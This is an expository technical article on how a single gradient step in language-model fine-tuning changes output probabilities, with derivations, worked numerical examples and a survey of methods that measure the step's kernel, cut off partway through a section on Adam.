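# How one gradient step changes a language model's output probabilities, and what it tells us about fine-tuning over many steps

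## Gradient steps, output probabilities and behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers fine-tune a model so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, solves mathematics problems or writes in a certain style. Fine-tuning makes many small updates to the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Because all the model's answers depend on the same parameters, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to prompts that are not in the training data.

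Suppose a developer trains a model on question A, "What is the capital of Australia?", with the answer "Canberra". One update makes "Canberra" a more probable reply to that question. It also changes the probabilities that the model replies "Wellington" or "Canberra" to question B, "What is the capital of New Zealand?", even though the developer didn't train the model on question B. For a single small update, a short formula gives a good estimate of both changes to question B. Real fine-tuning takes many more updates. For example, three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 940 updates. Does the first update's effect on question B predict how the model will answer it after the last update?

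### From a prompt to a sampled answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

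$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer text, and goes on until the model emits a token that marks the end. (It can also skip the lottery and take the most probable token each time, which engineers call greedy decoding.) The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

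$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny and awkward to work with, so researchers take natural logarithms, and the product becomes a sum. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and the closer to zero it lies, the more probable the answer.

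### Losses and gradient steps

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model does on an example. For a prompt with a given answer, the loss is usually the negative log of the probability the model gives that answer. If the answer is the single token "Canberra", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives it a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way:

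$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses one example or a small random batch, because using the whole data set for every update would take too much computation. Most fine-tuning runs use Adam, a variant that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. One-step theory mostly simplifies this to plain gradient descent.

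During training, the model receives the prompt and the data set's own preceding tokens at each position, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the data set's next token. This is called teacher forcing. Ren (2025) notes in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the one-step approach, that in ordinary use the model instead continues from tokens it has generated itself. Teacher forcing makes the mathematics much easier, because the text on which each prediction depends stays fixed while the parameters change. It also means that the loss contains no direct information about what the model would have written on its own.

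### What the methods of fine-tuning do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with written answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. The answers come from people or another model and stay the same throughout the run, regardless of what the model being trained would generate.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which an annotator has marked as better. In the pipeline that OpenAI introduced in 2022, developers first trained a separate reward model to imitate these judgements, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Its loss falls when the log-probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured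 against a frozen copy of the starting model. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall while both answers become less probable. Unlike SFT, DPO also includes an update designed to lower the probability of a given answer, which researchers call a negative gradient.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. The reward may come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of this kind since 2024, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Because the current model generates the training examples, they change as the model changes.

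LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts which parameters training can change, and developers combine it with any of the methods above. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. Training updates only the thin matrices. A gradient step on question A affects question B only through the parameters it changes, so the same example and loss can change the output probabilities for question B by a different amount under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

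A single analysis can cover SFT, DPO and GRPO because, as Ren points out, all their losses involve gradients of the log-probabilities of answers. The methods differ in where the answers come from, how much weight each answer gets, and whether that weight can be negative.

### Logits, log-probabilities and sampled behaviour

Claims about what fine-tuning "does to an answer" can refer to the logit of a token, the log-probability of a fixed answer, or the text sampled from the model. These can move in different directions. The example below uses question B again, but with a vocabulary of only three tokens. The numbers are invented, and the changes are far larger than one real step would cause.

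| Next token after question B | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | 2.0 | 2.2 | 66.5% | 62.4% |
| Auckland | 1.0 | 1.0 | 24.5% | 18.8% |
| Canberra | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0% | 18.8% |

The step on question A raised the logit of "Wellington" by 0.2, but its log-probability fell by 0.06 because the logit of "Canberra" rose by more. "Auckland" lost almost a quarter of its probability even though its logit did not change. A logit change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the other logits at the same position changed.

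Whether the model's behaviour has changed depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the model still replies "Wellington", but with sampling, the share of wrong replies has risen from about 33% to about 38%.

The log-probability of a single answer becomes a poorer guide to behaviour as answers get longer. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, its log-probability is about −10.5, and the model would write it word for word roughly once in 38,000 attempts. If training then raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the answer's log-probability rises by 1. That looks like a large effect on a training curve, but the model still writes that exact answer only about once in 14,000 attempts, too rarely for a user to notice the change. A user might notice a change in how often answers have some property that a great many possible answers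 share, such as being a refusal or containing a correct proof. The frequency of that property is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that have it, so one particular refusal can become less likely while refusals as a whole become more common.

Teacher forcing further widens the gap between measured probabilities and behaviour. The log-probability of a fixed answer is calculated by scoring each token given the preceding tokens in the data set, but a sampled answer may differ from the first word onward. If the model now begins with "Sorry" where it used to begin with "Sure", the probabilities later in the old answer have little bearing on what the model generates.

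Researchers deal with this in different ways, so it helps to check which quantity a result concerns. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the one-step formula only to the first token of the answer, to keep the calculation manageable. This seems reasonable for refusals, which can often be recognised from the first word, but not for behaviour that depends on the whole answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text, uses the average log-probability per token so that long and short answers can be compared. Neither quantity measures how often a model behaves in a given way.

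### Where the one-step analysis comes from

The idea of tracing a prediction back to single training examples is older than language models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique from robust statistics to estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had been missing. Their estimate avoids retraining, but it needs the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, so it doesn't cover the steps along the way. Jacot and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a kernel made of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on two examples. It measures how far a step on one example moves the output on the other. They proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely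 wide layers, a result restated in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024), but this doesn't guarantee a constant kernel in real networks, which have finite width. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which estimates the drop in test loss at each step as the learning rate times the inner product of the loss gradients on the training example and the test example. It then adds up the estimates for the steps that used the training example. On a small network for handwritten digits, the single-step estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the one-step view to fine-tuning language models. They track the log-probabilities of many possible answers rather than a single loss,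 and they use the result to interpret both SFT and DPO.

In May 2026, Huang, Chen and Dong linked this work on probabilities to behaviour in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Citing Ren and Sutherland, they wrote that earlier research "has begun to characterize one-step probability dynamics". But they found that this research lacked a definition of aligned behaviour general enough to be useful and simple enough to calculate with, and an account of how such a quantity changes under fine-tuning. They proposed a definition based on the probability that a sampled answer has the desired property. Their main theorem covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they consider it unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

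## The first-order formula for one gradient step

Ren and Sutherland's formula estimates how one gradient step on question A (the capital of Australia) changes the probabilities of all possible replies to question B (the capital of New Zealand). It multiplies the learning rate by two matrices and a vector. The derivation takes one Taylor expansion and two uses of the chain rule, and Ren works through it line by line in the thesis. We begin with answers that are one token long because they are the easiest case.

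### Deriving the formula

Let $x_u$ be the training example, with target token $y_u$, and let $x_o$ be the observed example. In the capital-city case, $x_u$ is question A, $y_u$ is "Canberra" and $x_o$ is question B. The vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model has $d$ parameters. The column vector $p(x_o)$ contains the probabilities of the $V$ possible next tokens after $x_o$, and $\log p(x_o)$ contains their logarithms.

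A function of one variable changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved. A log-probability depends on $d$ parameters, so its change is roughly the sum of $d$ such products, one for each parameter. Doing this for all $V$ tokens gives the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$\log p^{t+1}(x_o) - \log p^{t}(x_o) = \nabla_\theta \log p^{t}(x_o)\,(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) + O(\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|^2)$$

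The gradient here is a table with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the rate at which token $i$'s log-probability changes with parameter $k$. The last term, the remainder, is the part of the change that this linear estimate leaves out. It shrinks with the square of the length of the parameter change, so halving the step divides it by about four.

A plain gradient step on the training example supplies the parameter change:

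$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)\big)^\top$$

The symbol $\top$ turns the gradient from a row into a column, so that the shapes match. The parameters influence the probabilities only through the logits $z$, so the chain rule splits both gradients at that point:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x_o) = \nabla_z \log p(x_o)\;\nabla_\theta z(x_o), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) = \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)\;\nabla_\theta z(x_u)$$

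Putting the pieces together gives

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \log p(x_o)}_{A(x_o)}\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top}_{K(x_o,\,x_u)}\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)^\top}_{G(x_u,\,y_u)} + O(\eta^2)$$

or, in short, $-\eta\,A K G$ plus a remainder of order $\eta^2$. All three factors use the parameters from before the step. From right to left, they follow the path of the update. The residual $G$ is the push that the loss exerts on the logits of the training example. The kernel $K$ carries that push over to the logits of the observed example, and the centring matrix $A$ turns logit changes into log-probability changes. The product $-\eta K G$ is itself useful, because it is the first-order change in the observed example's logits.

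The same formula applies to a batch of examples. The batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so to first order, the effect of a step on the batch is the average of the effects of separate steps on each example.

### The residual, the kernel and the centring matrix

In terms of the logits, the supervised fine-tuning loss on a single token is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) = -z_{y_u} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

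The derivative of the second part with respect to $z_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The first part contributes $-1$ for the target token and nothing for the others. So

$$G(x_u, y_u) = p(x_u) - e_{y_u}$$

where $e_{y_u}$ is the one-hot target, a column with a 1 in the target's row and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the model answers question A with "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "Sydney" with 0.4 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. The residual is then −0.5 for "Canberra", 0.4 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for "Melbourne". Because the step goes against the gradient, it pushes "Canberra" up and pushes "Sydney" down four times as hard as "Melbourne". The entries always add up to zero. If the model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the residual is close to zero and the step changes very little.

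The target can be a distribution instead of a single token. Huang and colleagues start their proofs with the one-token case and also use the whole distribution of answers in the data as the target. The residual is then the model's probabilities minus the data's. Other training losses also change $G$, but not $K$ or $A$.

The kernel has one entry for every pair of tokens:

$$K_{ij}(x_o, x_u) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial z_i(x_o)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial z_j(x_u)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

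Suppose $i$ and $j$ are both "Canberra". A parameter adds a positive amount to the sum if increasing it moves the logit of "Canberra" in the same direction on both questions, and a negative amount if it moves the two logits in opposite directions. If the two logits depended on entirely separate parameters, the entry would be zero, and raising the logit on question A would not change the logit on question B. Under LoRA, the sum includes only the trainable parameters.

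The kernel $K$ doesn't depend on the target answer. If the developer mistakenly trains question A on "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the residual changes but the kernel between the two questions stays the same. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of prompts, so researchers who measure it rely on approximations or summaries.

The derivation uses the kernel's value at the current parameters, so the kernel doesn't have to stay constant during training. Ren introduces an assumption about stability only to follow trends over many steps, and notes that the one-step equations hold without it.

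The centring matrix comes from differentiating $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to each logit. The result is

$$A(x_o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(x_o)^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For any column of logit changes $b$, multiplying by $A$ does this:

$$(A b)_i = b_i - \sum_j p_j\, b_j$$

It subtracts the average logit change, with each token weighted by its current probability. To first order, then, a token becomes more probable if its logit change is greater than this average. In the earlier example, "Wellington" became less probable even though its logit rose, because the weighted average rise was slightly larger, at 0.22.

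Centring also removes any change that all the logits share. Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head*, start from this property to design an optimiser for the output layer. They point out that adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix leaves every probability unchanged, however large the update is by the usual measure of matrix size.

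The weights in the average are the observed example's own probabilities, so the same logit changes can have different effects on two prompts. If a token already has a probability of 0.99, the average changes by almost as much as the token's logit, so a change in that logit barely affects the token's log-probability. If the token's probability is 0.01, the same logit change shifts its log-probability by nearly the full amount. Ren describes this as the model stabilising its own changes in confidence.

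### A worked example with four tokens

The formula is exact in the logits, and simple enough to do by hand, if training changes only the last layer of the model. Let $h$ be the feature vector, the list of numbers that the frozen layers compute from the prompt. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, so that $z = Wh$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $G h^\top$. A step on a prompt with features $h_u$ therefore changes the logits of a prompt with features $h_o$ by

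$$\Delta z(x_o) = -\eta\,(h_o \cdot h_u)\,G(x_u, y_u)$$

The kernel here is the inner product of the two prompts' feature vectors, times the identity matrix. If the prompts have similar features, the inner product is large and positive, so a gradient step on one prompt moves the other's logits in the same direction. The step has no effect on the other prompt's logits if the feature vectors are orthogonal.

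Let the observed prompt be the training prompt itself, so that the inner product is the squared length of $h$. The vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The step trains on the third token, and the learning rate times the squared feature length is 0.5. The residual is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the third entry, and the logit changes are −0.5 times the residual. Their weighted average is

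$$0.60(-0.300) + 0.25(-0.125) + 0.10(0.450) + 0.05(-0.025) = -0.1675$$

Subtracting this average from each logit change, which means adding 0.1675, gives the first-order changes in log-probability.

| Token | Probability before | Residual | Logit change | First-order change in log-probability | Exact change in log-probability | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.60 | −0.300 | −0.1325 | −0.1616 | 0.5105 |
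| 2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.125 | +0.0425 | +0.0134 | 0.2534 |
| 3 (trained) | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.450 | +0.6175 | +0.5884 | 0.1801 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.025 | +0.1425 | +0.1134 | 0.0560 |

The trained token, token 3, gained the most probability. Tokens 2 and 4 also became more probable, even though the step lowered both of their logits, because it lowered token 1's logit much more. The decrease in each untrained token's logit is proportional to that token's probability. Token 1 lost about nine percentage points, of which eight went to token 3 and the rest to tokens 2 and 4.

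For a step like this one, with frozen features and the same prompt, there is a simple test for which untrained tokens rise. To first order, token $i$ rises if

$$p_i < \sum_j p_j^2 - p_{y_u}$$

The squared probabilities sum to 0.435 and the trained token has probability 0.10, so any untrained token whose probability is below 0.435 − 0.10 = 0.335 becomes more likely. This effect depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. If the three untrained tokens had started at 0.30 each, then by symmetry all three would have become less likely.

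The first-order estimates have the right signs, but they are not equally good. For the trained token the estimate is about 5% too high, and for token 2 it is more than three times the true change. Yet the absolute error is the same for all four tokens, 0.0291. This follows from the exact expression for the change, which holds for any logit changes:

$$\Delta \log p_i = \Delta z_i - \log \sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j}$$

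The first-order version replaces the last term, the log of an average of exponentials, with the average of the logit changes. That term doesn't depend on $i$, so the error is the same for every token and cancels in the ratio between any two probabilities. The log of such a ratio is the difference between the two logits, a fact Somasundaram and colleagues use in their analysis. Token 3 began at about 0.17 times the probability of token 1 and ended at about 0.35 times. The ratio grew by a factor of exactly $e^{0.75}$ because token 3's logit rose by 0.75 relative to token 1's.

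With frozen features, the first-order estimate is also never too low, because the log of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents. The estimate can therefore be positive when the log-probability falls slightly, but not the reverse. If we double the step in the example, the estimated change for token 2 becomes +0.085, but its log-probability actually falls by 0.049, which takes its probability from 25% to 23.8%.

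With a step one-tenth the original size, token 2's probability rises by 0.0040, compared with an estimate of 0.00425. The error is about 0.00025, less than a hundredth of the original error. If a model's feature vector has 4,096 entries, each about one in size, its squared length is about 4,096. Multiplying that by a learning rate of 0.00001 gives about 0.04, which is close to the smaller step, so the original example exaggerates the error for such a model.

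With frozen features, the kernel is proportional to the identity matrix, so a push on "Canberra" moves only the logit of "Canberra". In real models, the layers below can change as well, and the kernel then also links different tokens. In an analysis of reinforcement learning, Ren lets both the output matrix and the features vary, and finds a second term in the kernel proportional to $WW^\top$. Its entry for two tokens is the inner product of their rows in the output matrix. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" have similar rows, changing the features to raise one logit tends to raise the other too. Ren then drops this term because it takes far more computation than the inner product of the features, and Ren expects the features to hold enough information about which tokens are alike. That expectation is a hypothesis. The four-token example also omits this term.

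### Answers of many tokens

In an answer of several tokens, each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Teacher forcing keeps those earlier tokens fixed, so predicting the fifth token is an ordinary one-token problem whose prompt includes the first four tokens of the answer. A causal mask stops each position in the network from reading later tokens, so the model can make all these predictions in a single pass without seeing the tokens it has to predict.

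Let the training answer $y_u$ have $L$ tokens and the observed answer $y_o$ have $M$ tokens. The loss is a sum over the $L$ training positions, so its gradient is a sum as well, and each training position adds its own term to the change at observed position $m$:

$$\Delta \log p_m(x_o, y_o) = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $p_m$ lists the probabilities of all $V$ tokens after the prompt and the first $m-1$ tokens of the observed answer. The residual $G_l$ is the model's probabilities at training position $l$ minus the one-hot column for the training token at that position. The matrix $K_{m,l}$ is the kernel between the text up to observed position $m$ and the text up to training position $l$.

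To get the change in the log-probability of the whole observed answer, one picks out the entry for the token that actually stands at each position and adds these entries up:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) = -\eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l\big]_{y_{o,m}} + O(\eta^2)$$

For a 200-token training answer and a 100-token observed answer, the double sum has 20,000 terms. Some are positive and some negative, so the total may be small even when the changes at individual positions are large.

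Many of the terms are close to zero, because much of any text is predictable. Suppose the training answer begins "It is Canberra", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.3, 0.98 and 0.5 in turn. The target entries of the three residuals are −0.7, −0.02 and −0.5. The word "is" adds almost nothing to the update, most of which comes from the opening word "It" and the city name "Canberra". A single answer can therefore have a large effect through its style and a separate one through its content.

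Since the kernel now compares prompts together with partial answers, the formula also applies to two different answers to the same question. Ren uses it to ask how learning one answer changes the probability the model assigns to another. At the first token, both answers follow the same prompt, so this case matches the four-token example, with one residual and two tokens competing for the same probability. Once the answers diverge, how much learning one affects the other depends on how similarly the model processes the two partial answers.

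The same expansion applies to reinforcement learning, because a sampled answer is a fixed text by the time of the update. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applies it to the next-token probabilities after each partial answer. The sign in front of the learning rate is positive there because the update uses gradient ascent on expected reward instead of gradient descent on a loss.

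### What the remainder depends on

The notation $O(\eta^2)$ shows how the error shrinks with the learning rate, but not how large it is at any given learning rate. For one token $i$ after the observed prompt, a standard bound on the Taylor remainder is

$$|R_i| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,\eta^2\,\|\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2\,\|G(x_u, y_u)\|^2$$

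The norm with the subscript "op" is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. $C$ is the greatest curvature of the token's log-probability along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. Ren gives the remainder in this form without the constant. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also leaves out the residual, which doesn't change the order of the error because the length of $G$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

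In practice, though, the same step can be small enough for a good estimate on one prompt and too large on another, because the constant depends on the observed example while the other factors on the right depend on the training example. Long answers can also increase the error. The remainder for a whole observed answer is a sum of $M$ remainders, and the update grows with $L$ if the loss sums over the training tokens instead of averaging them.

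Part of the curvature comes from the softmax, and this part causes the error in the four-token example. The error from the softmax depends only on how much the logits move relative to each other. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest logit changes. In the example the gap is 0.75, so the error can be at most 0.070, and the actual error is 0.029.

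The rest of the error comes from the network. When the hidden layers change, the logits are no longer linear in the parameters, and the kernel at the end of the step differs from the kernel at the start. This error can have either sign and can differ from token to token, so it can change how tokens rank by gain. The bound on the softmax error does not cover it.

Measured errors in the first-order estimate for a single step vary widely. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which credits each training example with its share of the change in validation loss, reports errors generally below 10% for the first-order estimate of one update's effect. Adding the second-order term brought the error below 4%. However, an average loss is easier to estimate than the log-probability of one token, because errors on different tokens can cancel.

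*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) comes closer to the quantity in the formula because it tracks the loss on individual tokens, which is minus the log-probability of the correct token. The researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of small language models and moved the parameters by varying amounts along the next update. Most token losses changed almost linearly. Computing a separate gradient for every token would have required too much compute, so they estimated each slope from a small move along the update. After the fast early fall in the loss slowed, the correlation between these linear estimates and the actual changes was close to 1. They also fitted a quadratic curve to the loss along the update direction and found that its curvature was high early in training and then declined.

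This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a model well past that early phase. But it isn't a test of fine-tuning, and a high correlation doesn't rule out errors in size. In the four-token example, the correlation between the first-order and exact changes is exactly 1, even though the estimate for token 2 is more than three times too large.

*LCA* (2019), which divides the change in loss at each step among a network's parameters, describes the first-order estimate as often inaccurate because of curvature. It instead computes the gradient at the start, middle and end of the step and averages them, giving the middle gradient four times the weight of each of the others. If the error is still too large, it divides the step into shorter pieces.

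The kernel can change a great deal in one step. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) examines methods that adjust a model of images and text to each new input at test time. It compares the kernel before and after one step of the size the method actually uses. The difference between the two kernels was 1.75 times the size of the original, and the largest eigenvalue, a measure of the strongest coupling, rose from 84,000 to 230,000. The paper therefore limits its theoretical claims to the gradient with respect to the logits and makes none about which logits rise. If that gradient is zero, the parameter gradient is also zero, whatever the kernel is. The figure of 1.75 doesn't carry over to fine-tuning a language model on a data set, which differs from test-time adaptation, but it shows that the effect of a single step isn't necessarily small. Anyone who has the model can check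 the first-order estimate by comparing it with the actual change in log-probabilities after the step.

### When the formula applies

Ren assumes that the network is differentiable near the current parameters and that its gradients stay bounded, and calls these assumptions mild. A remainder of order $\eta^2$ strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption, that the gradients do not jump. Some networks use activation functions with a sharp corner, where the slope does jump, and Ren mentions smooth replacements as one way engineers keep training stable.

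Gradient clipping also limits the remainder by shortening any gradient that exceeds a chosen length, which limits the parameter change. The formula still applies to a clipped step, but with a smaller effective learning rate.

The formula also assumes that the update depends only on the current example or batch, which is true of plain gradient descent but not of Adam. The first-order expansion remains valid for Adam, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) applies it by taking the inner product of the validation loss gradient with Adam's actual update. But because that update includes gradients from earlier examples and rescales each parameter's gradient differently, the result no longer reduces to the residual of one training example multiplied by $K$ and $A$. After an Adam step on question A, part of the change on question B may come from examples the model saw several steps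 earlier.

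## How training on one example moves the model's answers to others

The kernel determines how much of the change from training on question A carries over to question B. This is easiest to see in a handwritten-digit classifier, which has only ten possible outputs. Ren took one gradient step on an image of a "4", with a learning rate large enough to make the effect visible. The step made the label "4" more probable for that image and for an image of a "9", but hardly changed the predictions for an image of a "0".

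The step made the network worse at recognising the nine. The residual pushed up the logit of "4" on the image of the four, and parameter changes that do this also tend to raise that logit on the image of a nine. The kernel between the four and the zero is small, so the step raised the logit of "4" only a little on the image of the zero.

Two examples are similar under the kernel if the same small changes to the parameters move the same logits on both. Ren found that this similarity usually agrees with what people see, and that "5" and "8" are another closely linked pair. But the similarity depends on the network and its parameters, so two networks can have different kernels for the same two images. It also depends on the length of the gradients, not just their direction, so an example whose logits are very sensitive to the parameters can have large kernel entries with many others, even if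 it has little in common with them.

### Comparing prompts with partial answers

In a language model, the kernel compares two texts, each made up of a prompt and the answer so far. When questions A and B are each followed by "It is", the name of a city should come next in both texts, so we expect training on "Canberra" in the first to noticeably change the next-token probabilities in the second. The effect may be quite different earlier in the answer to question B.

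*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* splits the kernel into a part that comes from the output layer and a part that comes from the layers below:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = (h_o \cdot h_u)\,I + W\,\frac{\partial h_o}{\partial \phi}\left(\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} W^{\top}$$

Here $x_o$ and $x_u$ include the partial answers, $h$ is the feature vector, $W$ is the output matrix and $\phi$ stands for the parameters below the output layer. In the four-token example $\phi$ was frozen, so the kernel was only the term with the identity matrix.

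That term distinguishes poorly between contexts. The average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of different texts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two openly available language models. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are orthogonal.) Whenever the inner product of the features is positive, this term raises the log-probability of the trained token more than that of any other token, and the context affects only the size of the increase. This term alone would therefore make a step on "Canberra" favour "Canberra" after question B, and even after a request for a soup recipe if the inner product were positive. A step on "Canberra" can raise the log-probability of "Wellington" more than that of "Canberra" on question B only if the lower layers change too.

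### What researchers compute instead of the full kernel

At two bytes per entry, a kernel of 2.5 billion entries takes up 5 gigabytes for a single pair of positions. Storing the kernels for every pair of positions between a 200-token training answer and a 100-token observed answer would take 100 terabytes, so researchers compute something smaller.

| Quantity | Main cost | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
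| Frobenius norm of the kernel | Calculating or estimating the kernel's entries | The sign of the effect, and which token affects which |
| Kernel for a few probable tokens | One backward and two forward passes per training token | All other tokens |
| Inner product of loss gradients | One backward pass per example, and one stored number per parameter | Effects on tokens outside the observed answer |
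| Inner product after random projection | The same passes plus the projection, but only a few thousand stored numbers | Weak effects as well, which are lost in the noise |
| Kernel at the first token only | One pair of positions instead of thousands | Everything after the first token |

The kernel's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, puts an upper bound on how strongly training on one example can move another's logits. But a kernel and its negative have the same norm, so you can't tell from a large norm whether training on question A helps or hurts the model's answer to question B.

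*Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates the norm without building the full table of gradients. For one token at the end of the training prompt, a backward pass gives the gradient of its logit with respect to the parameters. The researchers move the parameters a tiny distance along this gradient and, separately, the same distance in the opposite direction, running the observed prompt each time. The difference between the two sets of logits, divided by the total distance, gives one column of the kernel. They repeat this for the most probable tokens and, to save computation, use the gradients of only some parameters, such as those in the last few layers. The calculation therefore leaves out tokens that are improbable before training, even if training later makes them common.

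The inner product of loss gradients keeps the sign. If we multiply out the three factors of the first-order formula for a single observed answer, we get

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

TracIn uses the same inner product. It shows whether training on answer $y_u$ makes answer $y_o$ more likely, but not what happens to the alternatives to $y_o$. The main difficulty is storing the gradients, since each one takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number.

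Random projection reduces this by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with, say, 8,192 rows. Each shortened gradient takes up 16 kilobytes, and the inner products approximate the original ones with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 1.1%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths. That's accurate enough to find the examples with the strongest influence. But if two gradients have a cosine of 0.005, the typical error is larger than the inner product itself, and even its sign is unreliable.

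Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, train on one example and measure the change in the log-probability of an observed example, so they don't have to calculate the kernel. They square this change and divide it by the squared lengths of the factors $A$ and $G$. At a fixed learning rate, this gives a lower bound on the squared norm of the kernel, up to a constant. They used this method on models that take images and text, which they trained to solve jigsaw puzzles. The observed examples tested an older skill, finding a described object in a picture.

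Training on bare puzzle answers gave much larger kernel values than training on answers with written reasoning, and it did far more damage to the older skill. On one benchmark of that skill, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 6.1%. It fell to 74.2% with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and to 84.6% with reasoning sampled from a copy of the model that had learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning. Yet in this model the GPT-4o reasoning generally had lower kernel values than the sampled reasoning. The norm therefore ranked the damage from these two in the wrong order, which is possible because it doesn't measure the direction of the effect.

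### How Adam and LoRA change the kernel

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. If we ignore Adam's averaging of the gradients themselves and collect these scaling factors in a diagonal matrix $P$, the kernel becomes

$$K_P(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\; P\; \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$$

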